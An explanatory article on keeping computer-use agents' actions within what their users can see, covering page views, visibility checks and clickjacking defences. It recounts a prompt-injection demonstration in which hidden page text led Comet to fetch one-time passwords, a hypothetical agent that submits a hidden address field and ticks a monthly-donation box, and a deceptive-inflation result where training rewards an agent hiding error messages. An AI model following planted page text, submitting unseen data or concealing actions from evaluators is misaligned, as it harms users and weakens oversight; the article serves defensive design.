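# Keeping an AI agent's actions within what its user can see

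## What the user sees and what the agent can act on

A computer-use agent is a program that operates a browser, a phone or a desktop on someone's behalf. A language model receives a description of the interface and picks an action, such as a click or a line of typing. The software around the model, known as the harness, performs that action and returns a new description. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished. People use these agents to fill in forms, book trips and buy things, often inside their own accounts, so the agent acts with its user's authority. Perplexity's browser Comet and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome are examples.

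Much of the web's security assumes that a person is looking. Browsers require the user to click before a page can open a pop-up, ask before a site can use the camera, and show the site's address at the top of the window. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, points out that these protections assume the user performs each action and sees each page, which is no longer true once an agent drives the browser. One remedy is to confine the agent to controls that its user could see at that moment (a visibility rule). Another is to show the user each important action before it runs. Both are visibility-based oversight, because they rely on a person's view of the interface, or of a description of the action, to catch what an agent should not do. But the agent and its user often work from different versions of the page.

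### Three views of one page

A screenshot is the view closest to the user's. The model receives an image and answers with the coordinates at which to click or type. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several platforms, captures the entire device screen at every step to match what a human user perceives. An agent with only this view has roughly its user's limits. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) notes that such an agent may have to scroll and take another screenshot before it can choose a button below the bottom edge of the window. The match is still imperfect, because a screenshot can preserve text too faint for people to notice. *When Agents See Differently* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls this gap human-agent desynchronization.

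A second view comes from the Document Object Model, or DOM, which is the browser's internal tree of everything on a page, displayed or not. The page's scripts work on this tree, and the browser applies the page's styling to it to draw what appears on the screen. An agent that reads the DOM can find text and controls far below the visible part of the page, parts that the styling hides, and fields that the site never meant to display. It also has to process a lot of markup. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which reports on a year of running a commercial browser agent, describes one text box, labelled "Total Weight (kg)", that took more than 100 lines of HTML.

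Browsers also maintain an accessibility tree, a simplified version of the page made for screen readers, and many agents use it. It lists controls by role and name, so the weight field is reduced to two entries, a heading and a text box. *Snapshots*, from the documentation for the browser-automation tool Playwright, shows the model receiving a line such as *checkbox "Toggle Todo"*, followed by a short reference like e10. To tick the box, the agent sends back e10 without using the box's position on the screen.

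The accessibility tree and the screen leave out different things. W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* describes a heading that stays in the tree even though styling has pushed it thousands of units above the top of the page, where nobody can see it. Setting display:none removes an element from both the screen and the tree, while the attribute aria-hidden removes it only from the tree. A hidden input, a form field that the site declares as hidden, is absent from the tree, but the browser still submits it with the form, as Iqbal notes. According to Vardanyan, a snapshot of the tree may not record which elements cover others, so an agent may click a background button while a dialog lies on top of it.

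| Element | User's screen | Screenshot | DOM | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button inside the window | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checkbox below the window's edge | After scrolling | After scrolling | Yes | Yes |
| Text that styling pushes off the page | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Field with display:none | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hidden input | No | No | Yes | No |
| Control marked aria-hidden | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
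| Button underneath an open dialog | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |

A current agent may switch between the views in these columns within one task. Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, *Browser use tool*, describes a tool that offers both screenshots and the accessibility tree. The tool's command for reading a page returns visible elements by default. With the setting "all", it also returns elements outside the viewport (the part of the page inside the window). The harness in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) filters more strictly, dropping every element that is off-screen, undisplayed or covered before the model receives the tree. Whether a model receives hidden controls therefore depends on a setting that the user has probably never heard of.

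### Reading what the user cannot see, and acting through it

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how an agent observes software, which determines what it can know, from how it executes actions, which determines what it can cause. Problems can arise in either, and they call for different remedies.

Problems with what an agent reads are usually called prompt injection. An attacker puts text in material the agent will read, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This works because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one body of text and cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. For example, an attacker who can only post a product review could use it to get the agent to open the user's mailbox, because the agent acts with the user's permissions. Security researchers call a program in this position a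 confused deputy.

Vardanyan describes a demonstration by the security team at Brave, whose browser competes with Comet. The team hid instructions in a web page, using white text on a white background and HTML comments. When the user asked Comet to summarize the page, it followed the hidden instructions, went to other sites and fetched one-time passwords from the user's email. Every control Comet used could have been in plain view, in which case a visibility rule would have permitted each click. Anthropic warns customers that Claude sometimes follows instructions in page content even when they conflict with the developer's. It trains its models to resist such instructions and scans what the browser returns for signs of them. Iqbal quotes OpenAI as saying the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

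Text the user can't see can steer an agent even if it contains no instructions. In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) ran agents on a copy of an Austrian news site. The agents ignored banners whose appeal was purely visual and clicked them only after the researchers added button overlays or off-screen text labels. Those were 2025 models that mostly worked from the DOM, but the effect comes from how they read the page, so it would affect any agent that reads the page the same way.

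An agent can change something through a control that its user never saw, and current tools make this easy. Anthropic's toolset includes a command that sets a form field's value directly. The agent supplies the field's reference and a value, which is true or false for a checkbox, and the command's description does not require the field to be inside the window. Acting by reference is useful because it still works when the layout changes and reaches controls that are hard to hit with a pointer. Scripts can reach further, since code that works on the DOM can set any field in it. OpenAI recommends that developers let its GPT-6 Astra model operate interfaces by writing code, and OpenAI's *Computer use*, an earlier edition of the same guide, describes models trained to switch between visual interaction and work on the DOM. Anthropic also offers a JavaScript command but leaves it off by default because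 it widens what a manipulated page could make Claude do.

An agent can cause this second kind of failure without an attacker, just by trying to complete a form on a legitimate page.

### A donation form

Suppose a user named Ana asks an agent to give 50 to a charity in her name. The agent has access to a profile with her name, home address and a note that she is a regular donor. The charity's page shows a name box, an amount box and a Donate button. An unticked box labelled "Repeat monthly" is below the bottom edge of the window. The form also contains an address field that styling has pushed off the left side of the page, where scrolling can't reach it, and a hidden input with a session token, a code the site uses to recognize Ana's visit.

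A screenshot agent fills in the two boxes it can see and clicks the button. A DOM agent finds five fields. A careful DOM agent would leave three of them alone, but suppose this one tries to complete the form and ticks the box because of the note about regular giving.

| Field | What Ana sees | Screenshot agent | DOM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Her name | Reads the box, submits her name | Reads the box, submits her name |
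| Amount | 50 | Reads the box, submits 50 | Reads the box, submits 50 |
| Repeat monthly | Nothing | Does not read it; box stays unticked | Reads it, ticks it, submits "on" |
| Address | Nothing | Does not read it; field goes out empty | Reads it, submits her home address |
| Session token | Nothing | Does not read it; site's value goes out unchanged | Reads it; site's value goes out unchanged |

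In both runs, Ana sees her name and the number 50 appear and the button go down, and she believes she has made a single gift of 50. After the DOM agent's run, however, she has agreed to pay 600 a year and has given her home address to whoever runs the page. The browser doesn't prevent this, because it ignores whether a control is displayed when it assembles a submission. WHATWG's *Form control infrastructure*, part of the standard that browsers follow, requires the browser to go through the form's controls in DOM tree order and collect their names and values. A ticked box with no value of its own is submitted with the value "on".

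The accessibility tree includes content outside the viewport, so an agent reading an unfiltered version would find both the monthly box and the address field. With Anthropic's default reading command, the agent would learn of neither until it asked for elements outside the viewport.

The screenshot agent has risks too. Suppose the charity had ticked the monthly box in advance. The screenshot agent would submit a monthly gift without knowing it, and so would Ana if she filled in the form by hand and did not scroll. The DOM agent would at least read that the box was ticked, and could untick it or tell her. Knowing about things off the screen can therefore protect the user. This is a reason to apply a visibility rule to what the agent does and to handle what it reads by other means. Such a rule would hardly limit the agent in the case of the monthly box, because Anthropic's toolset has a command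 that scrolls a given element into view. The agent could scroll first and tick the box once it was in Ana's window. Scrolling would not make the address field visible, so an agent under the rule would have to leave it empty.

### Why the rule cannot be "submit nothing hidden"

The session token in Ana's form is harmless, and so are most hidden inputs. MDN's *&lt;input type="hidden"&gt; HTML attribute value*, a reference page for web developers, gives two common uses. One is to identify the record being edited. When someone edits a blog post, the page holds the post's number in a hidden input, and the server uses it to find the post to update. The other is to hold a security token against cross-site request forgery, an attack in which one site makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site in the visitor's name. W3C's *HTML* (2012) includes the hidden input as a normal part of the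 language, for values that the user is not supposed to examine or change. An agent that refused to submit hidden fields would fail on ordinary edit forms and many logins, with no gain in safety.

A workable rule has to concern the values and choices that the agent itself sets. The token passes because the site wrote it and the agent left it unchanged, as Ana's browser would have done without an agent. The address fails, and so would a change to the post number. If an agent rewrote 34657, the user would see the text of one post on the screen while the server updated another.

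A rule that covers only what the agent itself sets leaves some awkward cases. It does not cover the pre-ticked monthly box, because an agent that leaves the tick in place has set nothing, but Ana still pays. Visible choices can also have invisible consequences. Picking a day in a calendar widget often makes the page's script write the date into a hidden input. Under WHATWG's standard, a control's value is internal state and may differ from what the user typed. If someone types "three" in a field that expects digits, the stored value does not change. The standard also lets the page's scripts alter the collected entries at submission. Even if an agent used only visible controls, the data the browser sends could therefore differ from what the screen showed.

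### Four conditions

For Ana's view of the page to protect her, four things have to be true at once.

1. The screen displayed the element. The monthly box and the address field both fail here, and no amount of attention from Ana would have helped.
2. The user looked. Anthropic's *Simplify your browsing experience with Claude for Chrome* presents it as a feature that Claude keeps working when the user switches to another tab. In the side panel that Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes, the starting mode is "Automatically approve", in which Claude works continuously and pauses only when something needs the user's approval. Speed matters as well. Iqbal cites a test in which researchers sent Comet shopping for an Apple Watch at a counterfeit Walmart site. On some attempts Comet entered the stored card and address, never checked with the user, and had paid within seconds,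 which leaves little time to look even for someone at the screen.
3. The user understood. Had the monthly box been in the window under the label "Become a sustainer", Ana might have watched the tick appear without realizing that it meant a charge every month.
4. What the screen showed is what the agent did. Clickjacking, where a page tricks people into clicking a disguised or invisible control, breaks this condition. So does a request for approval that mentions a gift of 50 and leaves out the word "monthly".

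A visibility rule addresses only the first condition. It can guarantee that the monthly box was in the window when the agent ticked it, but Ana may have been reading her email at the time. An approval prompt is meant to secure the second and third conditions at one chosen moment. It does little good if the fourth fails, because Ana would then be paying careful attention to a description of something other than the agent's actual action.

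### What "see" means for a user with a screen reader

The conditions above assume the user can see, as does the usual technical vocabulary. W3C defines visible content as content that people can perceive through sight, including anything they can scroll into the window. By that definition, Ana's monthly box was visible all along, but a rule about what the user could see at that moment is stricter. A blind user who works with a screen reader perceives the page through the accessibility tree, as speech or braille, and the table of views shows how much that can differ from what is on the screen.

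Web designers use this difference for good reasons. web.dev's developer guide *Hiding and updating content* gives CSS that shrinks text to a single pixel and moves it 10,000 pixels to the left, so that screen readers announce it but nobody sees it. The University of Illinois' *Hiding Content Techniques* lists aria-hidden as doing the opposite, removing an element from the accessibility tree while leaving it on the screen.

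If Ana used a screen reader, it could announce the address field that styling had pushed off the page like any other text box, so she would have a better chance of catching the agent than a sighted user. If the designer had instead put the monthly box in the middle of the window and marked it aria-hidden, a sighted user would see the tick, but Ana might hear nothing. She could still land on the box with the keyboard, which W3C warns is confusing. An element should count as seen by her only if the screen reader exposes it and she has reached it. A visibility check based only on pixels would stop the agent from using the address field, which she can hear, and let it tick the monthly box, which she might not hear. An agent that reads the accessibility tree comes closer to her view of the page than one that reads screenshots.

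## How software can check that a control is visible

For a sighted user, a visibility check has to infer what the screen shows from the browser's data about each element, such as its size, its styling and what lies on top of it. Browsers have no single function that does this, but they have several narrower ones that a harness can combine.

### The check, step by step

Suppose an agent wants to act on a control at a certain point in the window. Before passing the action on, the harness could run a check like this:

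```
visible(control, point):
  control has no box, or is set to visibility:hidden   -> no
  control is under 8 pixels wide or high               -> no
  opacity of control x opacity of its containers < 0.9 -> no
  point is outside the window                          -> no
  something else is drawn over control at point        -> no
  a click at point would reach something else          -> no
  contrast of label against background < 3             -> no
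  all of this has held for under 500 milliseconds      -> no
  otherwise                                            -> yes
```

Chrome's designers chose the contrast limit and the half-second wait for the browser's permission buttons. The 8 pixels and the 0.9 are only examples. Software has to multiply the opacity of a control by the opacity of each panel around it, because a solid button inside two nested half-transparent panels appears at a quarter of its full strength.

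Two lines cover covering because a page can separate what people see from where their clicks go. A picture styled with pointer-events:none lets clicks through to whatever is beneath it, so a click can reach a button that nobody can see. A fully transparent layer leaves the button beneath it in view but takes the click.

The standard formula for contrast is (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05), where L1 is the luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one. Luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black on white scores 21, white on white scores 1, and plain orange on white scores about 2, which fails. For a checkbox, the check has to measure the contrast of the label, which is usually a separate element. Otherwise it could pass a checkbox whose box is visible but whose label, "Repeat monthly", is white on white.

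On Ana's donation form, the check gives these results:

| Control | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name, amount, Donate button | Yes | In the window, solid, uncovered and legible |
| Repeat monthly | No, then yes | Outside the window; passes half a second after the agent scrolls to it |
| Address | No | Outside the window, where scrolling cannot reach |
| Session token | No | Has no box on the page |

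The check's result for the session token doesn't block any action, because the agent leaves the token alone. The check would also miss a monthly donation box that was ticked in advance. A harness could catch this by checking every field just before the form is submitted and listing any whose value the user hasn't seen. It would have to skip hidden inputs, because otherwise every session token would trigger a warning. A dishonest charity could then put the monthly choice in a hidden input.

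### Checks that a click will land

Software testers already need a similar check, because a test is useless if its clicks land on the wrong thing. W3C's WebDriver standard defines commands for controlling a browser from another program. When the browser receives a click command, it scrolls the element into view and finds the centre of the part inside the window. If the element is still not in view, the command fails with the error "element not interactable". If something else covers that point, the error is "element click intercepted". Otherwise the browser moves a simulated mouse to the point and clicks.

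A hit test at the centre of a control shows that a click there would reach the control, but not that anyone can see it. The test ignores opacity and colour, and it checks only one point, so a button covered everywhere except its centre passes.

The rules for typing are looser. The browser scrolls to the field and then requires only that the field can take keyboard focus. Under the standard, Ana's agent could not click the off-page address box but could type her address into it. Another WebDriver command runs a script in the page without checking the elements that the script changes. Selenium, a testing tool built on WebDriver, blocks typing into hidden inputs, so a tutorial by Baeldung, a site for Java programmers, uses this command to set the value with one line of JavaScript.

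Playwright's *Auto-waiting* lists more checks. Before Playwright clicks an element, the element must be visible, stable, enabled and the first thing the click would hit. "Visible" means only that the element has a box larger than zero and is not set to `visibility:hidden`. A fully transparent element therefore counts as visible. So does an element 1,000 pixels to the left of the page, according to Playwright's own tests. "Stable" means the box has not moved for two consecutive animation frames, about a thirtieth of a second on most screens. If the control is below the window's edge, Playwright scrolls to it before clicking.

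Playwright runs different checks for different commands. Filling in a text box skips the test for covering elements, and pressing a key or choosing a file to upload skips every check. Playwright would fill in Ana's address field even though it is off the page. Developers can also turn off the test for covering elements when clicking by adding a "force" option. Cypress' *Interacting with Elements* describes another testing tool that, like Playwright, refuses to click covered elements but ignores opacity.

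All three tools err towards reporting a control as visible. This suits testing, where the developer usually wrote the page and mostly wants to avoid tests that fail for no good reason. An agent harness built on one of these tools will err the same way on pages that strangers wrote.

### Checks against deception

Browser makers designed stricter checks to stop clickjacking. One of them is in version 2 of Intersection Observer, a browser feature that a page's scripts can use to detect when an element enters the window. Version 2 also reports whether the element is visible. This check is most useful for content inside another site's page, such as an advert in a frame, because the advert's code cannot inspect the surrounding page to check whether something covers the advert.

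As web.dev's *Trust is good, observation is best* explains, the browser may report "not visible" for an element in plain view, but must never report "visible" for one that is covered or visually altered. An element fails if its opacity, or that of an element containing it, is below 1, even at 0.99, where nobody would notice the difference. It also fails if it has a filter or a distorting transformation, or if the browser cannot be sure that nothing covers it. A separate proposal, also named isVisible, would do the opposite, allowing false positives but ruling out false negatives (vmpstr, 2022).

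Even the strict version of Intersection Observer does not check colour, so white text on a white background can pass. It also ignores fully transparent elements that cover a control, according to a browser test reproduced by Searchfox, an index of browser source code. It can therefore confirm that a button is in view when an invisible layer above it would take the click. WebDriver's test does detect such a layer.

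The browser sends these reports at most once every 100 milliseconds, and the site decides how long a control must have been visible before it accepts a click. In web.dev's sample code, an advert must have been visible for 800 milliseconds. WebDX's *Intersection observer visibility tracking* lists the feature as available in Chrome and Edge but not in Firefox or Safari.

Chrome builds on Intersection Observer for buttons that ask for sensitive permissions. *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (Chrome for Developers, 2026) announced a location button that sites can add from version 144. *Introducing the &lt;usermedia&gt; HTML element* (Viana and Le, 2026) describes one for the camera and microphone from version 151. Both replace a general permission element that Chrome tried out in versions 126 to 143. The browser supplies each button's label and limits how the site can style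 it.

WICG's *The HTML Permission Elements*, a draft specification and not a W3C standard, sets rules for when a permission button responds to clicks. The button does not respond while it is covered, distorted or partly outside the window, while its contrast is below 3, or while its colours are at all transparent. It also stays inactive for 500 milliseconds after the page inserts or moves it, or after a temporary problem ends. It does not respond to clicks that a page's script generates. Frontend Masters' *The Enforced Accessibility of the Geolocation Element* shows that a white button on a white page can be found, but clicking it does nothing.

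The general element, documented in Chromium's *Technical README*, has one more safeguard. Clicking its button only opens a second prompt, which the browser draws itself, so a site cannot obtain a permission by tricking someone into a single click.

| Mechanism | Fully transparent control | Control off the page | Covered control | White on white | Minimum time | Errs towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
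| WebDriver click | Passes | Fails | Fails if covered at its centre | Passes | None | Visible |
| Playwright click | Passes | Fails | Fails if covered at the click point | Passes | Two frames | Visible |
| Playwright fill | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | None | Visible |
| Intersection Observer 2 | Fails | Fails | Fails unless the cover is transparent | Passes | The site decides | Hidden |
| Permission element | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | 500 ms | Hidden |

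The permission element is the strictest because the browser controls much of how it looks. A browser could control an ordinary Donate button this way only if charities stopped designing their own. The permission element also offers little protection from an agent's mistakes. A harness usually sends clicks through the browser's automation interface, and the browser treats them as genuine input, so an agent's click would count as Ana's. An agent confined to the page could not press the second prompt, but an agent that controls the whole desktop could.

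A harness could combine WebDriver's test of where a click lands with Intersection Observer's report and a contrast measurement. It would still need a policy for doubtful cases, since refusing every button at 0.99 opacity would stop the agent from working on many legitimate pages. *Mediums* (Luo, Jin and Du, 2013) addresses this problem on phones. It defines visual integrity as the user perceiving the same thing as the system, and judges that no system could fully preserve it with the technology of the time. The software it describes discards the first touch on an embedded page that might be obscured and warns the user with a vibration, a sound or a message. If the user touches the page again, the touch goes through. An agent could similarly pause and ask the user, at least when using the control would spend money or send personal data.

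### What a check can miss

Mozilla's bug report *Firefox should not autofill passwords when the form fields are invisible* has been open for about ten years. One commenter argued that detecting invisible forms is not feasible because there are thousands of ways to hide one. A page can move the form off the screen, shrink it to nothing, cover it or match its colours to its surroundings. Another participant, Matthew N., suggested using Intersection Observer but expected an arms race. A third agreed that "invisible" is hard to define, but replied that leaving apparently hidden fields empty is still much safer than filling them.

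The infeasibility argument is strong against software that checks for a list of styling tricks, because an attacker needs only one trick that is not on the list. It is weaker against software that checks the finished image, for example a browser that draws the page with and without the control and compares the two results. All the tricks on that list would leave the two images identical, as would many that nobody has thought of yet. InContext, an early defence against clickjacking, compared images in a similar way. This method requires extra drawing before every action.

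Software that compares images needs a threshold for how large a difference a person would notice. Near-white text, at 250 on a brightness scale that ends at 255, has a contrast ratio of only 1.04 against white. Most people would see a blank area, but a model could still read the letters from the screenshot's pixel values. A minimum contrast ratio works for plain text on a plain background. Over a photograph, the contrast changes from one letter to the next, and whether a person can read the text also depends on their eyesight and their screen.

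The screenshot an agent receives can also show less detail than the user's screen. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K display, which shrinks to about 5 pixels when the harness reduces the screenshot to 1280 by 720. A visibility check should therefore use the page as it appears on the user's display, not the image the model receives.

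A check can also be out of date by the time the agent clicks, because a page's script can swap one button for another in between. The risk is greater for software that finds controls by description. Playwright's documentation gives the example of a disabled "Sign Up" button that the page replaces with a new, enabled one. Playwright clicks the replacement, which is convenient in a test, but the replacement may not have been there when the agent chose what to click. WebDriver refers to one particular element and returns the error "stale element reference" if that element has left the page. That protects against replacement, though a script could still change the same button's label or purpose. Repeating the check immediately before the click leaves less time for the page to change.

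Checking a control cannot protect a value once the agent has entered it. The commenter on the Firefox bug describes a script that shows a form, waits for the browser to fill it, copies the password and removes the form, all within milliseconds. The charity's page could similarly bring the address field into the window, leave it there for a second and copy Ana's address as soon as the agent typed it. The agent would have followed the visibility rule, and Ana could have watched this happen without being able to stop it.

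### Comparing the request with the screen

Another approach is to check the outgoing request against what the screen showed. *Gyrus* (Jang, Chung and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that does this, under the policy "What You See Is What You Send". The system was meant for computers infected with malware, so it ran outside the user's operating system. It placed a secure text display over the application's own and checked that outgoing data matched the text on it. If malware had altered the data, Gyrus blocked the traffic and told the user. The paper's abstract gives email and online banking as uses and reports negligible delay.

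According to Georgia Tech, where the project was based, Gyrus assumes that in most text-based applications the screen shows everything the user intends as text, and that the user corrects anything that is wrong. Gyrus also needs rules, written in advance, to decide whether a request fits what the user intended.

On Ana's form, this comparison would find her name and the number 50 both on the screen and in the request. The "on" from the monthly box and her home address would be in the request but not on the screen, so the software would block the request. Unlike a check on the controls the agent uses, the comparison would also catch a monthly box that was already ticked, or a script that changed 50 to 500 as the form was sent. It would not catch a script that copied the address and sent it separately, unless it examined that request too.

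The software would again need an exception for the unchanged session token. Dates would need a rule too, because a calendar may show "24 December" but send 2026-12-24. A bank could write such rules for its own forms, but an agent that visits any site its user names would need them for forms that nobody has examined.

Shuang, Wong and Lie (2020), in *Using Context and Interactions to Verify User-Intended Network Requests*, argue that matching the request to the user's input is not enough, because the rest of the screen may have misled the user. In one of their examples, malware puts a false donation page around a genuine payment form, and the user sends money to the attacker. In another, the user types 100 but the display leaves out the last zero. The user sees 10 and adds a zero, so the screen shows 100 while the computer holds 1000.

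The VInt system takes screenshots continuously while someone uses a sensitive form. It uses image analysis and text recognition to check that the screen showed the words and pictures the service sent, and to read the user's entries from the screen. It accepts the request only if the request follows from those entries. The team rejected the simpler option of one screenshot at the end because an attacker could show the user one page and swap in another just before the capture. Recording at fixed intervals has the same weakness.

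In tests on 119 commercial web pages, VInt was 98.2% accurate and in most cases took 0.165 seconds at a resolution of 1920 by 1080. If that accuracy held in everyday use, VInt would be wrong about once in 55 checks.

Two of VInt's assumptions fail for agents. It trusts the website and treats malware on the user's computer as the attacker, but in Ana's case the charity's page may be deceptive. It also treats activity on the physical keyboard and mouse as evidence that a person entered the values and checked them. An agent's typing doesn't show that, and Ana may be in another tab. Comparing the request with the screen can show that the screen was accurate, but someone still has to read the screen. This comparison also differs from effect binding, which makes an approval valid only for the exact action the user approved.

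### Where to impose the rule

A developer who wants an agent to follow a visibility rule can filter what the model receives, block actions in the harness or train the model.

Filtering removes unseen elements from the page description before the model reads it. The model then has no way to refer to Ana's address field, and it never reads instructions an attacker has hidden in undisplayed text. But it also misses information that could protect her, such as the fact that the monthly box is already ticked. Filtering also does not stop the agent from acting on elements missing from the description. An agent that moves through a form with the Tab key can land in one of these fields, and a script that fills in every empty text box will fill it too.

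The harness can run the visibility check on each action and block those that fail, without changing the information the model receives. The check applies whatever the model was trying to do, including when an attacker's text has misled it. This works only if the check covers every way the model can act on the page. Clicks are the easiest to check. For typing, the harness has to find out which field has the keyboard focus. The Enter key is awkward because pressing it in a text box often submits the form, even if the Donate button is out of view. Scripts are the hardest because one script can change any number of fields, and a harness can't reliably predict its effects by reading it. The harness could forbid scripts or compare the form before and after one runs, but the comparison comes too late if the script has already sent something.

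Training could make the model leave unseen fields alone even where the harness has no check. It produces a tendency rather than a guarantee, and much depends on who gives out the reward. Lang and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when human evaluators see only part of what an AI system does. Write *s* for everything that happened in a run, G(*s*) for its true value and O(*s*) for what the evaluator saw. The evaluator cannot score G(*s*) directly. They consider each run *s′* that could have produced the same view, and weigh its value by how likely they think it is:

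G_obs(*s*) = Σ B(*s′* | O(*s*)) × G(*s′*)

B stands for the evaluator's beliefs. Training on these scores favours behaviour with a high G_obs, whatever its true value.

Suppose the charity's form accepts a donation only if the off-page address field is filled in. A donation that didn't give away Ana's address would be worth 1 to her. If the agent stops and tells her, that is worth 0.4. If it silently fills in the field, the donation goes through but gives away her address, which is worth 0.2. An evaluator who watches a recording of the silent run sees only a thank-you page and thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent gave something away, so they score the run 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. Training then teaches the agent to fill in the field, although Ana would have preferred it to stop.

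Lang and colleagues proved that if the behaviour with the best score is not truly the best, it must differ from the best behaviour in at least one of two ways, neither of which requires an intention to deceive. It may make evaluators overestimate the agent's work more than the best behaviour would, which they call deceptive inflation. In their example, an agent installing software hides error messages so that the log looks clean. Or it may sacrifice some real value to make good work more noticeable, which they call overjustification. An agent would do this if it scrolled slowly past every field just to look careful.

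This is a mathematical result about ideal training and a simplified model of evaluators, so it doesn't show how often real agents behave this way. It does identify a risk in training a visibility rule from screen recordings, because the recordings leave out the actions that the rule forbids. Developers can reduce the risk by basing the penalty on a log of every field the agent changed, visible or not. Lang and colleagues also found that allowing for the evaluator's limited view sometimes recovers the true values, but in other cases the feedback remains ambiguous.

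The harness is therefore the best place to enforce the rule, with training as a second layer. Filtering is more useful against hidden instructions than for limiting actions.

### What the rule costs

A strict rule also blocks some actions that the user would want. Anthropic's guidance from May 2026 describes drop-down menus that open as part of the operating system's interface, so a browser screenshot doesn't capture them. Ana would see the menu on her screen, but the model would not. Anthropic recommends that the model operate these menus with JavaScript, the keyboard or direct changes to the DOM instead of clicking. It also suggests keyboard shortcuts or the Tab key for very small targets. The testing tools do the least checking on actions made in these ways.

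For standard drop-down lists, a harness can avoid most of this conflict. When a WebDriver command clicks an option in a list, the browser checks that the list is in view and uncovered, then selects the option without needing the menu to be open on the screen. Playwright's command for choosing an option also requires the list to be visible, by Playwright's own loose definition. Afterwards, the closed list shows the choice, where Ana can see it. But these commands don't work on the menus that many sites build from scripts and general-purpose elements. On such a page, a harness that forbids scripts may leave the agent unable to finish a form that Ana could complete by hand.

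The rule also slows the agent, since a half-second wait before each action adds 30 seconds to a 60-action task. A harness could limit the wait to controls that pay, send or delete something, but it would need a reliable way to recognize those controls.

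## What clickjacking and autofill taught browser makers

Before there were AI agents, browser makers delayed clicks on sensitive buttons to stop clickjacking. Autofill raised a related problem, because a browser that completes forms may also fill in fields the user can't see. Autofill is the closer precedent for agents, since in both cases a program acts on the person's behalf. The clickjacking research, unlike the autofill research, includes experiments on how far seeing a control protects the person who clicks it.

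### How a real click becomes an unintended one

A web page can embed a page from another site in a frame. Sites often add Like buttons and payment buttons this way. The outer page's scripts can't press a button inside the frame, because browsers keep the two sites' code apart. But the outer page controls where the frame goes, how transparent it is and what covers it.

In a typical attack, the outer page shows a button offering a free iPad and places a fully transparent frame over it, with Facebook's Like button directly on top of the visible one. When the visitor clicks, the browser sends the click to the Like button, and Facebook receives an ordinary request from a logged-in user. The attacker can also cover only part of the frame, hiding the recipient and amount of a payment but leaving the "Pay" button visible, so that the user clicks it thinking they are making a different payment.

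*Clickjacking* (Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2012) describes two widespread campaigns known at the time. Both used people's Twitter or Facebook accounts to spread links to the attacker's site. Researchers had also demonstrated more harmful versions that switched on webcams or gave the attacker access to private data, but nobody knew how often criminals used them.

### Keeping pages out of frames

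Sites first defended against clickjacking with frame-busting scripts, which check whether their page is the outermost one in the window and, if not, try to break out of the frame. They were unreliable, partly because an attacker can stop scripts from running inside the frame.

Browser makers then let sites set rules that the browser enforces. A site can send the X-Frame-Options header with a page to stop the browser from showing that page in any frame. The frame-ancestors rule in Content Security Policy, a later standard, does the same. Both allow exceptions for named sites.

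Neither rule works for a control that is supposed to appear on other people's pages. Facebook would have to list much of the web as exceptions for its Like button. The rules also protect only the sites that use them. *On the Fragility and Limitations of Current Browser-Provided Clickjacking Protection Schemes* (2012) examined about 2 million pages and found that about 15% of the sites protected themselves against clickjacking. And the rules apply only to frames, so an attacker can open the target page in a separate window and get it under the visitor's pointer.

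A later change to cookies did more to protect sites that had added no defenses of their own. Browsers began to treat login cookies as "SameSite=Lax" by default, so they don't send the cookie when another site loads the page in a frame. The framed page then behaves as if the visitor were logged out, and a stolen click achieves little. Security Affairs' *DoubleClickjacking allows clickjacking on major websites* credits this change with the decline of the classic attack.

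Some buttons had to stay embeddable, so Facebook asked users to confirm their click when the request came from a blacklisted domain. ClearClick, part of a Firefox extension, compared the clicked object as it appeared on the page with the same object drawn on its own. It treated every frame from another site as a possible target, so it raised false alarms on legitimate pages and left the user to decide.

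### Visual and temporal integrity

Huang and colleagues argued that these attacks all work because the attacker's page presents another site's control out of context. They described a click's context in terms of three guarantees.

- Target display integrity: the user can fully see and recognize the control before acting on it.
- Pointer integrity: the user can rely on the cursor to show where a click will land. A page can break this guarantee by hiding the real cursor and drawing a false one elsewhere.
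- Temporal integrity: the user has had enough time to take in what they are about to click. People need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change on the screen, so a page can swap in a different button just before the click.

The first two together make up visual integrity. A fully visible button can still fail the third, for example by appearing under a finger that is already moving.

The InContext defence asks sites to mark their sensitive controls. When a user clicks one, the software takes a screenshot of that part of the screen through the operating system and compares it with an image of the control drawn alone on a blank surface. If the two differ, it cancels the click and informs the site. To prevent attacks that rely on timing, InContext also requires the control to have been fully visible and still for a set period. The researchers built a prototype for Internet Explorer 9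 that added about 30 milliseconds to a click in the worst case. It didn't include the defences against false cursors, which they simulated in their experiments.

### What each defence achieved

In February 2012, the team recruited 3,521 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each for a task of about a minute. They randomly assigned participants to 27 groups, most of which faced a simulated attack and a simulated defence. They analysed results from 2,064 people, after excluding 370 who had taken part before and 1,087 whose groups required a Facebook login that the team couldn't confirm.

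In the first experiment, a loud video advert played beside a "skip this ad" link. People who moved a false cursor to the link and clicked were really clicking a button that gave the site access to their webcam. In the second, participants double-clicked a decoy. After the first click, a window appeared under the pointer with a button that granted access to their Google account.

| Attack | Defence | Clicked the sensitive button |
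|---|---|---|
| None (comparison group) | None | 4 of 68 |
| False cursor | None | 31 of 72 |
| False cursor | Page may not hide the real cursor | 12 of 72 |
| False cursor | Screen freezes when the pointer reaches the button | 11 of 70 |
| False cursor | Screen freezes 20 pixels before the button | 3 of 72 |
| False cursor | Same, with the sound muted | 2 of 70 |
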